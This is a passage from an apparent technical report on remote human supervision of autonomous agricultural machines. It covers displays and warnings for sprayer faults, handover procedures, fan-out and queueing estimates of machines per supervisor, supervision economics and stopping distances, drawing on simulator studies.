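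Controllers without the side view performed much worse on this first failure than when the recommendations were correct. Performance fell much less among controllers with the side view. They also answered more questions about aircraft positions correctly and did slightly better during normal work, so in this test the additional display did not take enough attention to harm routine performance.

The side view gave controllers information about height that the radar picture lacked. The improvement may therefore have come entirely from seeing the traffic better rather than from understanding the software's reasons. On a farm, a written explanation and a camera behind the seeder would both count as transparency, but the experiment supports the camera more directly. Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment, which would also test transparency at a lower degree of automation, has not yet been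 done.

Checking a machine's reasoning can also take more effort than it saves. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. The study concerned checking in general, not a particular display, but it shows the risk of presenting an operator with every decision and the reasons for it. If a seeder travelling at 10 km/h changed its depth every 100 metres, the operator would have a new explanation every 36 seconds. Spending 5 seconds reading each one would take 14 per cent of their time.

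The earlier formula shows when this effort cancels the benefit. The supervisor who checks every 40 minutes, with a 50 per cent chance of spotting a silent fault at each check, finds it after a mean delay of an hour. If a better display raises that chance to 90 per cent, the mean delay falls to 24 minutes. But if the display takes so long to read that the supervisor checks only every 100 minutes, the delay rises back to about an hour.

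Bainbridge argued that if a person is to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. A depth controller with a few rules could meet this condition, but a learned image classifier cannot easily do so, because its calculation has no short series of steps for an operator to retrace. Highlighting the part of the image that influenced the model shows the operator where to look, but does not establish that the classification is right.

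Bainbridge also speculated that very clear displays might have a drawback. People remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, so a display that they understand without effort may teach them little about the process. A seeder display could allow for this by asking the supervisor for a judgement from the camera image before showing the model's, a few times a day when the machine can wait.

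For routine supervision, a display that people can read at a glance is better than a running explanation. A map of the day's depth changes, with a recent picture of the soil behind the seeder, might take 3 seconds to read, so checking it every 5 minutes would use 1 per cent of the supervisor's time. When the picture and the map don't match, the supervisor could tap once to see the reasons for a particular change.

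## Remote supervision through video, warnings and handover

Suppose a nozzle begins to clog on a driverless sprayer while its supervisor is in the farm office 4 kilometres away, searching the internet for a spare part. The sprayer has to detect the fault and alert the supervisor, who then has to work out what happened, choose a response and return control to the machine. Researchers have tested all of these steps in simulators except the return of control.

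The supervisor's location affects how quickly they can help. Edet and Mann (2020), in *Remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, considered four locations: another machine in the same field, the edge of the field, the farm office and somewhere off the farm. If the machine is a sprayer, a supervisor at the edge of the field can prepare the next tank and still walk over to check a nozzle. A supervisor in the office can do more unrelated work but takes longer to reach the sprayer.

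Ezeagba (2025), in *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, summarises Edet's list of what a display must let a supervisor do: start a job, monitor readings, see the machine's status and position, receive alerts, check its planned actions, and override it. *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers* describes a display based on an analysis of supervisors' requirements and general design guidelines. An evaluation found several strengths and some parts that needed improvement.

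### Detecting the fault

The machine control layer can detect a clogged nozzle by comparing the flow sensor's reading with the set flow. It should record which nozzle is clogged, how far the flow has fallen and when it began to fall. If the sensor fails, the sprayer sends no alert, and the supervisor's only evidence of a clog is the live video.

Panfilov's (2017) University of Manitoba thesis, *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, tested how well people find faults when supervising a machine remotely. Panfilov mounted four cameras on a small tractor and sprayer and staged faults while driving: closed nozzles, a wrong boom height, a wrong speed and a wandering path. Seventeen people then watched the recordings on one screen, with dials and icons on a second. They did 12 two-minute trials with both screens and 12 with only the dials and icons,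 marking the faults they noticed on paper.

Participants answered 93.3 per cent of questions correctly with the indicators alone and 84.2 per cent with both indicators and video, a statistically significant difference. The video trials imitated failed sensors by showing some faults only on camera. Participants found 35 per cent of the blocked nozzles and 27 per cent of the wrong speeds, but under 3 per cent of the wrong boom heights and none of the path deviations. Two of the cameras each showed three nozzles. At three nozzles per camera, the 48 nozzles in the example would need 16 cameras, and a supervisor who did no better than these participants would still miss most blockages.

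Video probably did harm by dividing participants' attention. They spent about half their time looking at the video screen at first, and about 30 per cent by the end. Accuracy fell most on the small dials, from 84.9 to 71.9 per cent correct when the video was on. The method may have exaggerated the problem, because participants in the video trials had to fill in a second paper form, which a real supervisor would not have.

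Nunoo, at the same university, found the opposite. Twenty participants detected sprayer faults more accurately with video and indicators than with indicators alone, and they rated the video display as more usable. Response times did not differ significantly between the two displays. The two experiments were small and used different displays, so a display's layout may matter as much as whether it includes video.

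All 17 of Panfilov's participants thought video should be available, 14 of them on demand and three all the time. The designers Edet and Mann consulted were divided about live video, though most thought it would reassure the farmer. Reassurance is a weak reason to include it. Nine of Panfilov's participants said that video made them more confident, yet their average confidence in the indicators was lower when the video was on (81 per cent compared with 87). Providing video on demand and relying on sensors to detect faults is a reasonable compromise.

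### Getting the supervisor's attention

If the sprayer loses its connection, its alerts cannot reach the supervisor, and the display may look the same as it does when everything is going well. The sprayer should therefore send a short status signal every few seconds, and the display should show a clear "connection lost" message when the signals stop. If the supervisor learns of the loss after 30 seconds, a sprayer moving at 12 km/h has already travelled 100 metres.

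The sprayer also needs confirmation that someone has seen the alert. A phone's automatic receipt shows only that the message arrived, so a person has to confirm that they noticed it. They may not respond because they have left the phone in another room or are already dealing with another machine. If nobody confirms within a set time, the sprayer can call a second person or stop.

Ezeagba tested how quickly people notice a warning when they are busy with something else. In the first experiment, 25 people sat in a tractor cab in a laboratory. They searched the internet on an upper monitor for answers to agronomy questions, which stood in for the other work a farmer might do, while a simulated sprayer ran on a lower monitor. When a fault occurred, the word "Alert" appeared on the lower monitor together with either a sound or a vibration at the wrist, and the participant pressed a button marked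 "Alert Perceived". Everyone tried both warnings in a quiet cab (44 decibels) and with recorded combine harvester noise (78 decibels).

| Warning | Average response, quiet cab | Average response, machine noise |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and vibration | 2.464 s | 2.452 s |
| Screen and sound | 2.498 s | 2.488 s |

Ezeagba reports that operators responded significantly faster to vibration than to sound in the quiet cab, but found no significant difference in noise. Ezeagba attributes the advantage of vibration to overloaded hearing, since a warning sound has to compete with the engine. But that would make vibration most useful in noise, where its advantage was not significant. The average advantage in the table is also nearly the same in both conditions, at 34 milliseconds in quiet and 36 in noise. Even if the difference is real, the sprayer travels only 11 centimetres in 34 milliseconds.

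Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 16 participants, who on average looked towards the warning within half a second in every condition, with no significant difference between sound and vibration. Most of the 2.5 seconds therefore passed after they looked. Nineteen of the 25 participants preferred vibration, partly because they found the sound hard to tell from the background noise. Some of the others found the sound less annoying and more like an alert.

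Other evidence supports using vibration in noisy places. Ezeagba cites a 2021 experiment by Edet and Mann that compared seven warnings. When there was tractor noise, people responded fastest to a warning that combined screen and vibration.

### Farming and non-farming participants

Ezeagba's last experiment produced a different result. Thirty people, five with farming experience, supervised two simulated cultivators and a planter through a display from the University of Technology in Dresden while machine noise played. The 25 without farming experience were significantly faster to look at the warning (p = 0.004) and to respond to it (p = 0.002) when it came with a sound. They also preferred the sound, while the five with farming experience preferred vibration.

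People who have worked with tractors may be used to ignoring engine noise and paying attention to what they feel through the seat and steering wheel. Nobody has tested this explanation, and five people are too few to establish what farmers prefer. Sound may also have done better in the last experiment because the vibration was harder to notice than in the first. The first experiment used a wristband that vibrated at about 180 hertz, a frequency Ezeagba chose because people feel it well, while the last used a strap round the waist that vibrated at 28 to 64 hertz.

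Most of the other differences in this experiment were not statistically significant:

- Both groups understood the two kinds of warning about equally well and equally fast.
- The farming group's higher usability ratings for vibration could have arisen by chance.
- When the warning came with a sound, the farming group judged its urgency correctly 86.7 per cent of the time, or in 39 of 45 answers. One summary in the thesis calls this "significantly lower", but its p-value is 0.147.

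Letting each supervisor choose between sound and vibration would suit both farmers and non-farmers, as long as the message also appears on the screen. Designers have no good basis here for giving the two groups different warnings. Supervisors should test their choice where they will work, because a vibration that is obvious at a desk may go unnoticed in a moving pickup.

The response times are also a best case, because the participants sat in front of the display and expected warnings, which came about once a minute in the later experiments. A supervisor whose sprayer has run for three weeks without a fault, and who now checks it less often, will probably take longer than 2.5 seconds.

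### Working out what happened

A supervisor who has noticed the alert still has to learn what is wrong. Ezeagba tested how well 25 new participants could do this with visual, sound and vibration warnings, each used alone. Each warning indicated whether the simulated sprayer's nozzle (N), boom (B) or tank (T) was normal or abnormal, and participants chose the matching condition from a list of six, such as "Nozzle is abnormal [Blocked]". The screen showed the letter in green for normal or red for abnormal. The sound and vibration warnings gave the letter in Morse code, with a change of frequency for an abnormal state.

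Another 25 people did a similar test of urgency, described below. The table gives the results of both.

| Warning | Correct condition | Correct urgency | Average time to judge urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured letter on screen | 145 of 150 (97%) | 201 of 225 (89%) | 7.0 s |
| Sound | 130 of 150 (87%) | 139 of 225 (62%) | 10.8 s |
| Vibration | 114 of 150 (76%) | 113 of 225 (50%) | 10.6 s |

The type of warning made a significant difference in both tests (p < 0.001), and 84 per cent of participants preferred the screen each time. However, the tests compared a letter that people could read on the screen with one they had to decode from Morse code. N (nozzle) is a dash and a dot, and B (boom) is a dash and three dots, so a listener cannot tell them apart until the signal ends. The results are a good reason to avoid codes, but they do not show that sound is a poor way to explain a fault.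 A spoken "nozzle nine blocked" might have worked as well as the screen.

Panfilov's results also favour simple symbols. A green circle marked a working nozzle and changed to a red square when the nozzle clogged. Participants detected 96 per cent of these faults with the video on and 97 per cent without it, so the distraction that affected their reading of the dials hardly mattered here. With a dial, the supervisor has to look at the needle and judge whether it is in the wrong place, but the icon's colour and shape show directly that a nozzle is clogged.

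The supervisor may then want video from the machine. Edet and Mann (2020), in *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, observed a sprayer operator at work and identified nine zones that he looked at. He spent 39 per cent of his time looking at the zone ahead of the sprayer. A forward view is therefore a sensible default, although one operator is too small a sample to settle the design. The forward camera is little use for the clogged nozzle, so the display should open the camera nearest to the fault.

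Video may reach the supervisor late. According to Nunoo, Green and colleagues found in 2021 that video delay rose markedly with resolution. Where mobile coverage was good, the mobile network carried high-resolution video with less delay than a radio link, but they advised alternatives such as radio where coverage was weak. If the video is 2 seconds old, a sprayer travelling at 12 km/h is 6.7 metres ahead of the position shown on screen, so the supervisor might see a clear track when the sprayer has already reached a fallen branch.

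On a weak connection, the sprayer should send a text message first, then one still picture, and video only if the supervisor asks for it. At 0.5 megabits a second, a 300-byte text message takes about 5 milliseconds to send, plus the network's own delay, while a 200-kilobyte picture takes 3.2 seconds. Every picture needs to show when the camera took it, because a frozen image of an empty field looks the same as a live one.

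### Choosing a response

The supervisor can let the sprayer continue, stop it at the end of the pass or stop it immediately. The right choice depends on what will happen next, and predicting this is the projection level of situation awareness. In Ezeagba's urgency test, the correct answer was to check the nozzle at the next refill for a slight loss of flow, stop at the end of the pass for uneven flow, and stop immediately for a complete blockage. The screen showed the urgency as yellow, orange or red, while sound and vibration used three frequencies.

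Participants chose correctly in 89 per cent of cases with the screen's colours but only half the time with vibration. They also answered significantly faster with the screen, by 3.6 to 3.8 seconds, during which the sprayer would travel about 12 metres. The test measured how well people could decode an urgency level more than whether they could foresee the result of a fault. Since the machine has already set that level, it can state the recommended action in words instead of leaving people to decode a signal.

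A person who understands the fault may still step in when the machine would have done better alone. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* with 27 staff and doctoral students from the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University. Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The robot got stuck or wasted time at planned points, and participants could help once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint. They all saw the same recorded run until they stepped in. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

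The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover. The novices tended to react to clear signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. One experienced participant said after intervening that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

Robots helped by experienced or intermediate participants went on to explore significantly more of the tunnels than robots working alone. The difference was not significant for robots helped by novices (p = 0.13), and some of the novices' interventions reduced the area explored. In one tunnel, some novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage it could not easily handle. In another, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty there until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored.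 Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of who would help. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experienced participants at 6.8, while intermediates gave only 4.2. Eight people's ratings were missing. The statistical analysis treats each person's four tunnels as independent results, which gives the comparison between groups 96 degrees of freedom instead of 24. This probably makes the effect of expertise look more certain than it is, especially with only five experienced participants.

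When a sprayer tries to flush its own nozzle, a new supervisor may stop it before it has finished. The display should therefore show that the sprayer is flushing the nozzle and when it will stop trying. This is a design judgment, because Jiang and colleagues did not test such a message. But most of their participants preferred a robot that asks for help to one whose supervisor has to decide when it needs help, and this preference did not differ significantly with expertise.

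### Returning control to the sprayer

In the example, the supervisor stops the sprayer at the end of the pass, and a colleague drives out to clean the nozzle. The sprayer can then resume, but the experiments offer little guidance on this step. Jiang and colleagues ended each simulation when the participant placed a waypoint, Panfilov's participants only marked faults on paper, and Ezeagba's only pressed buttons and chose from lists. The following procedure is therefore a design judgment:

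1. The colleague cleans the nozzle, moves clear and releases the sprayer with a switch on the machine.
2. The supervisor checks a new picture and sends a command to resume. The command includes the number of the stop it answers and a time limit, for example 10 seconds.
3. The sprayer rejects the command if it arrives late or if anything has changed since the supervisor sent it.
4. The sprayer tests the flow through the nozzle, then starts to move.
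5. The display changes from "stopped" to "working automatically" only when the sprayer confirms that it has resumed.

The time limit guards against a delayed command. Suppose the supervisor sends "resume" just as the connection drops, then phones the colleague, who goes back to tighten the nozzle. If the connection returns four minutes later and the old command gets through, the sprayer could start with someone beside the boom. With a 10-second limit, the sprayer would reject the command and stay in its safe state. The switch on the machine gives separate protection if the colleague turns it off again before approaching.

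The fifth step prevents a different error, in which the supervisor believes the sprayer is working while it stands still. This could happen if the display changed as soon as the supervisor pressed the button and the command was then lost. An agronomist with the same app could also restart a sprayer that the supervisor believes is stopped, so the display needs to name the one person who currently has control.

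The sprayer must also return to the area it missed. If the flow began to fall at 10:36 and the pass ended at 10:45, the sprayer travelled about 1.8 kilometres with the faulty nozzle. With nozzles 50 centimetres apart, the affected strip covers about 900 square metres. Respraying the same distance with the whole boom would cover 4.3 hectares and give most of it a double dose. The sprayer should therefore record the strip's position from the first abnormal reading and open only that nozzle when it goes back.

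### Who took part in the tests

None of the simulator experiments in this table tested a group of working farm staff. Some participants had farming experience, but that can mean anything from a childhood on a farm to a current farm job.

| Test | Participants | Farming experience |
|---|---|---|
| Panfilov, video and indicators | 17 | 5, of whom 2 had operated a sprayer |
| Ezeagba, noticing a warning | 25 | 14, of whom 10 had driven a tractor or operated a sprayer |
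| Ezeagba, identifying the condition | 25 | 11, of whom 8 had operated a tractor or sprayer |
| Ezeagba, judging urgency | 25 | 9, of whom 7 had operated farm equipment |
| Ezeagba, two cultivators and a planter | 30 | 5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, tunnel robot | 27 research staff and students | Not a farm task |

In Panfilov's experiment, participants without farming experience found slightly more faults than those with it, but the difference was not significant. Matching a needle to a red zone may not require knowledge of spraying. No test in the table covered deciding whether a half-blocked nozzle matters on a particular crop, which does require that knowledge. The sprayer operator Edet and Mann observed was doing his normal work, but he was driving the machine, not supervising it remotely.

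### What a handover message should contain

The message below hands the decision about the clogged nozzle to the supervisor. "Evidence" means that an experiment supports the item, at least indirectly, but no experiment has tested the whole message.

| Item | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A request for help | "Sprayer 2 needs your decision" | Evidence from outside farming: most of Jiang and colleagues' participants preferred the robot to ask. |
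| The fault | "Nozzle 9 partly blocked" | Evidence: Ezeagba's participants identified conditions best from letters on a screen. Using full words is a design judgment. |
| Urgency and recommended action | Orange: "Stop at the end of this pass" | Evidence for the colour, from Ezeagba's urgency test. Stating the action is a design judgment. |
| What happens without a reply | "Will stop at 10:45 if you do not answer" | Design judgment |
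| What the machine is doing now | "Still spraying at 12 km/h" | Design judgment |
| The reading and its history | "Flow 40% of normal, falling since 10:36" | Evidence for sensor readings, from Panfilov. Adding the history is a design judgment. |
| A picture, with video on request | Still image of nozzle 9 | Mixed evidence: video reduced fault detection in Panfilov's experiment and improved it in Nunoo's. |
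| The time of the message and picture | "Sent 10:42:05, picture 10:42:03" | Design judgment, because video can arrive late. |
| The available commands | "Continue", "Stop at end of pass", "Stop now" | Design judgment |
| The conditions for resuming | "Restart needs the switch on the machine and your approval" | Design judgment |

A locked phone may show only the first two lines of a message, so those lines should tell the supervisor what is wrong and how long they have to reply. The first four items fit into about 25 words: "Sprayer 2 needs your decision. Nozzle 9 partly blocked. Stop at the end of this pass. Will stop at 10:45 if you do not answer."

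## How many machines one person can supervise

The supervisor has about three minutes to reply to the message about the clogged nozzle before the sprayer stops. That may be plenty for someone with one sprayer, but a supervisor with ten machines could be busy with another one when the message arrives. Engineers estimate how many machines a person can handle from how long each machine runs without help and how long each intervention takes. The usual estimate is easy to calculate but tends to be too high.

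### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from the share of a person's time that each robot takes up. If a robot works acceptably for a time T without attention and then needs an intervention lasting s, it takes up s/(T + s) of the person's time. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

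fan-out = (T + s)/s = T/s + 1

Suppose each machine runs for an hour and then needs six minutes of help. The fan-out is 60/6 + 1, or 11 machines. The supervisor attends to one while the other ten run, and each machine needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one.

Real machines do not call for help in turn, although the formula assumes they do. It also assumes that an intervention takes the same time however many machines there are. Olsen and Goodrich themselves doubt this, because a person with more robots has more to remember about each. The amount of work can also limit the number of machines before the supervisor's attention does. If two grain carts are enough for a combine, a third adds nothing, even if the supervisor could easily manage it.

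### Fan-out in experiments

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. Groups of eight people raced for prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress at any moment.

| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
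| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path round obstacles within sensor range | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Better robots and an easier maze both raised fan-out, as the formula predicts. A lower-resolution screen, which made people scroll to see the whole maze, lowered fan-out for the planning robots from 5.11 to 3.97 in the harder maze. A farm supervisor who moves from an office monitor to a phone might also be able to supervise fewer machines, but the experiment tested only simulated robots, which never crashed.

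A high fan-out does not always mean that more work gets done. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89 because faster robots reached obstacles sooner. Multiplying speed by the number of moving robots gives 7.6 at the lowest speed and 8.0 at the highest, so the fleet covered ground at about the same rate. A manufacturer could therefore advertise more tractors per person by making them slower, without increasing the work done.

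The researchers had first tried to measure T by leaving a robot alone until it stopped. This overestimated how long operators would leave it alone in practice, because they redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave shorter tasks to robots they did not trust.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this behaviour into a new model that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out people achieve falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. For example, a supervisor who returns to each tractor after 20 minutes, although it could run alone for 60, has a fan-out of 20/6 + 1, or about 4, instead of 11. In the paper's own study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

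### When several machines call at once

Even a supervisor who trusts the machines completely will sometimes get two calls at once. A single-server queueing model with a finite number of machines can estimate the resulting delay. It assumes that one supervisor handles the calls in order and that a stopped machine makes no further calls until it is running again.

Let N be the number of machines, T the average running time between calls, s the average intervention time and r = s/T. The probability that no machine needs help is:

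P₀ = 1 / Σ [N!/(N − n)!]·rⁿ, summed from n = 0 to N

The average number of machines running is (1 − P₀)/r, and the average wait before the supervisor starts on a call is Ns/(1 − P₀) − T − s.

For five machines with T = 60 minutes and s = 6 minutes, r is 0.1 and the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.012 + 0.0012, or about 1.77. P₀ is therefore 0.56, and the average number of machines running is 4.4 (0.44/0.1).

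| Machines | Average number running | Average wait | Supervisor busy with calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | None | 9% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1 min | 27% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 3 min | 44% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 10 min | 79% |
| 11 | 8.4 | 13 min | 84% |
| 15 | 9.6 | 27 min | 96% |

At the fan-out of 11, the farmer gets 8.4 working machines instead of the ten that the simple formula predicts. The gain from each added machine shrinks well before that point. Going from nine machines to ten adds only 0.59 of a working machine, so the tenth pays for itself only if an hour of its work is worth at least 1.7 times its hourly cost.

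The waits matter most when a machine keeps working with a fault. With one person supervising five machines, the average wait would use up almost all of the three minutes given in the nozzle message. With ten machines, the sprayer would usually have stopped before anyone read the message.

The model leaves out the time a supervisor spends checking for faults that set off no alarm. With five machines, calls take 26 minutes an hour, which leaves more than half the supervisor's time free. A one-minute check of each machine every ten minutes would take another 30 minutes, filling almost the whole hour.

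The model assumes that the time between calls and the length of each intervention both follow exponential distributions, so calls come at random and intervention times vary widely around their average. Waits would be shorter if every intervention took exactly six minutes. Travel lengthens waits. If one call in five needs a visit that adds 30 minutes, the average intervention doubles to 12 minutes, fan-out falls from 11 to 6, and on average only about 3.6 of five machines are running, with an average wait of 12 minutes.

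### Storms and network outages

Assuming that calls arrive at random is also optimistic, because it treats faults on different machines as independent. In a storm, several machines can slip, clog or lose sight of the ground within minutes of each other.

If five machines stop together and each needs six minutes, the last one waits 24 minutes and the average wait is 12 minutes, compared with 3 when calls come at random times. With ten machines, the last one waits 54 minutes and the average is 27. Each intervention may also take longer, because the supervisor has to decide whether each field is still fit to work.

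A network outage stops the supervisor from answering calls. If ten machines each call for help about once an hour, about four will need it during a 30-minute outage, and all four calls will arrive when the connection returns. If every machine is designed to enter its safe state when it loses contact, all ten will be waiting for the supervisor.

A farm could have as many calls over a season as the queueing example and still lose much more work if those calls cluster on the worst days. The average number of interventions per hour is therefore not enough to set a safe ratio of machines to supervisors. The supervisor also needs a plan for hours when many calls arrive together, such as a command that stops the whole fleet or a second person to phone.

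### A scale based on the time between interventions

Researchers at the University of Illinois grade a field robot's autonomy by the time between interventions. *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, sets out the levels, and No-Till Farmer's *Know What You Want When It Comes to Autonomy* describes what each would mean on a farm.

| Level | Time between interventions | Where the person is |
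|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | Controls the robot fully by teleoperation |
| 1 | 5 minutes | Within sight of the robot |
| 2 | 1 hour | In the field or nearby, still monitoring |
| 3 | 8 hours | Oversees many robots, but may need to go to the field for repairs or batteries |
| 4 | 3 days | Off the site, with a reliable connection |
| 5 | More than 3 days | Off the site, while the robots learn from experience |

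The scale is useful to buyers because it describes how often the robot will interrupt them, which a list of sensors does not. But the times are targets, not measurements from a season's work. Two of the three researchers named by No-Till Farmer also founded EarthSense, which makes field robots.

The scale leaves out how long an intervention takes. With six-minute interventions, an hour between calls gives a fan-out of 11, but No-Till Farmer expects a person at level 2 to supervise only one or two robots, because that person must stay in the field and keep watching. The level 1 example is a GPS-guided tractor whose operator intervenes every five minutes. If each correction took five seconds, the formula would give a fan-out of 61, but the operator has to sit in the cab and so can run only one tractor.

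The time between interventions also leaves out faults that nobody notices. By this measure, a weeding robot that cut down crop plants all morning without stopping would appear more autonomous than one that stopped twice for help. A buyer should therefore ask for both this figure and the number of faults found only by inspecting the field afterwards.

### How much supervision pays

A farmer could reduce the delays by giving each supervisor fewer machines, but would then pay for more supervisors. Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2022), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, looked for the most profitable amount of supervision where no law sets one. They used the Hands Free Hectare linear programming model (HFH-LP), developed at Harper Adams University in England and named after the university's project to grow grain with autonomous machines.

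Linear programming finds the most profitable plan that fits within fixed limits. In its general form, the farm chooses how much of each activity, Xⱼ, to carry out:

maximise Σ cⱼXⱼ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼXⱼ ≤ bᵢ for every resource i, with no Xⱼ below zero

Here cⱼ is the return from one unit of activity j, aᵢⱼ is how much of resource i that unit uses, and bᵢ is how much of resource i the farm has. An hour of labour spent supervising a robot in May is not available for other work.

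Maritan and colleagues compared two baselines with four scenarios that differed in how much human intervention the robots required. The best level of supervision ranged from 13 to 85 per cent of the machines' field time, depending on the number of interventions, where the supervisor was and how many robots worked at once. All of these results are below the 100 per cent that, according to the paper, the European Union and California require. But the top of the range shows that an unreliable robot can need someone beside it for most of the day even if the law doesn't require it.

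An invented example shows how the three factors interact. A supervisor earns $20 an hour, an idle machine costs $80 an hour, and the drive to the field takes 15 minutes each way. A six-minute repair then takes 36 minutes of the supervisor's time, worth $12, and the machine stands idle for 15 minutes before help arrives, which costs $20. At $32 a visit, keeping the supervisor in the field is cheaper if the machine needs more than one visit every 96 minutes. With three machines in the same field, the threshold falls to one visit per machine every 4.8 hours (ignoring overlapping calls), because one wage covers all three.

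Results for large tractors are less favourable to autonomy. In *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines*, Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2025) adapted HFH-LP to a 2,610-hectare maize and soybean farm in Indiana. The model ran the farm's two tractors, combine and sprayer either conventionally or autonomously. They varied seven factors across 72,026 scenarios, including the machines' efficiency and the manufacturer's subscription fee.

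The study found that autonomous machines could be profitable on farms with severe labour shortages, but that conventional machines remained the most profitable choice where labour was reliable. The result depended partly on how much supervision the machines needed. The model varied this from 6 to 54 minutes of intervention per machine per hour, beyond normal repairs and logistics. By the fan-out formula, one person could supervise ten machines if each needed 6 minutes, but barely more than one if each needed 54. Such a wide range is reasonable for exploring possible outcomes, but a farmer would need a measured figure before using the model to decide on a purchase.

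### Several supervisors and several machines

A farm with ten machines and two supervisors can give each person five machines or let either person answer any call. If they share the calls, neither supervisor sits idle while a machine waits for the other. With the same hourly calls and six-minute interventions as before, sharing cuts the average wait from 2.8 minutes to about 1 and raises the average number of machines running from 8.7 to 9.0.

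Two supervisors sharing ten machines keep slightly more of them running than if each watched only five. The gain disappears if the average intervention rises from 6 minutes to about 7.2 because supervisors take longer over machines they have not been following. A reasonable compromise is for each supervisor to keep their own five machines and take the other's calls only when the other is busy.

The simple fan-out formula can't represent such arrangements. In the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) criticises existing models for handling only one-to-one interaction and for confusing what the robot can do with what the person does. Perkins develops a broader framework for predicting fan-out and tests it experimentally.

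Supervisors also have to decide which machine to help first. Answering calls in the order they arrive is fair but often wastes machine time. If one stopped machine needs 20 minutes of help and another needs 2, taking the longer job first leaves the machines idle for a total of 42 machine-minutes (20 + 22), while taking the shorter one first reduces that to 24 (2 + 22).

When the supervisor has to walk to each robot, the best order for helping them also depends on where they are. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) studies small robots that get stuck between crop rows, where remote control may be inadequate or impossible. It treats the task as finding a route through a dynamic graph, a network of points where the effort of moving between them changes. Each rescue changes the effort needed for the next because it moves the supervisor closer to some robots and farther from others.

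Going to the nearest stuck robot first can increase the total working time lost. Suppose one stuck robot is 4 minutes' walk to the north, and two others are each 5 minutes to the south and 1 minute apart. Each rescue takes 3 minutes. Starting with the nearest robot gets the three moving after 7, 19 and 23 minutes, a total of 49 robot-minutes lost. Starting with the pair in the south gets them moving after 8, 12 and 24 minutes, a total of 44.

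A person could work out the order for three robots on paper, but would struggle with ten robots and new calls coming in. In a poster from the same Illinois project as the autonomy scale, Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022) present the method as a way to help the supervisor choose, with the aim of improving the whole team's performance. Software that recommends an order could save time on a farm, provided the supervisor can overrule it when they know one field must be finished before rain.

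### The ratios companies give

The ratios companies give are well below the 11 machines per operator in the fan-out example. Bueno, the PTx sales director, told GaúchaZH that the company was working on "hive" or "swarm" arrangements and already considered three, four or even five machines per operator possible. The product was still being validated at the time.

Power Progress does not report exactly how many of U.S. Sugar's five tractors one operator supervises. Even if one operator oversaw all five, that ratio would apply only to a single shift. To keep one supervisor at the station around the clock, or 168 hours a week, the company would need at least four people on 40-hour weeks, plus cover for the remaining eight hours.

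The queueing formula shows what would have to be true for PTx's range to work. The figures below are the average number of machines running if each intervention takes six minutes:

| Average time between calls | Three machines | Five machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 minutes | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 1 hour | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 8 hours | 3.0 | 4.9 |

One person can plausibly supervise five machines if each needs help about once an hour, but not if each needs it every 20 minutes, because two of the five would then usually be standing still. Neither PTx nor U.S. Sugar says how often its machines need help or how long each intervention takes, and neither cites an independent test of its ratio of machines to people.

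PTx could collect this evidence during validation by recording when each alert goes out, when someone answers and when the machine starts moving again. The records would need to cover wet days and weak connections as well as good conditions. An outside body would also need to inspect the fields for faults that never produced an alert.

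## Automatic stops and the legal duties of the operator

Designers have the machine respond to urgent hazards because a supervisor, even one watching a single tractor, cannot respond in the second or two that may remain. The tractor's stopping distance depends on its speed, its brakes and whether a person or the machine triggers the stop.

### Stopping distance with and without a person

The distance a tractor needs to stop is:

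d = v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t₁ the time the sensors and software need to detect a person, t₂ the time a human needs to respond, t₃ the time before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. Assume that detection takes 0.5 seconds, the brakes act after 0.3 seconds and the tractor slows at 2 metres per second squared. If the machine decides alone, t₂ is zero. Assume also that a driver looking ahead, who does not wait for the sensors, reacts in 1.5 seconds, and that a remote supervisor sends a stop command 10 seconds after detection.

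| Speed | Machine stops itself | Driver looking ahead | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 1.6 m | 3.0 m | 15.5 m |
| 12 km/h | 5.4 m | 8.8 m | 38.8 m |
| 24 km/h | 16.4 m | 23.1 m | 83.1 m |

Ten seconds is an optimistic estimate of how quickly a supervisor will respond to a warning. In two tests, Ezeagba's participants took almost that long to acknowledge a warning and judge its urgency, even though they were expecting it.

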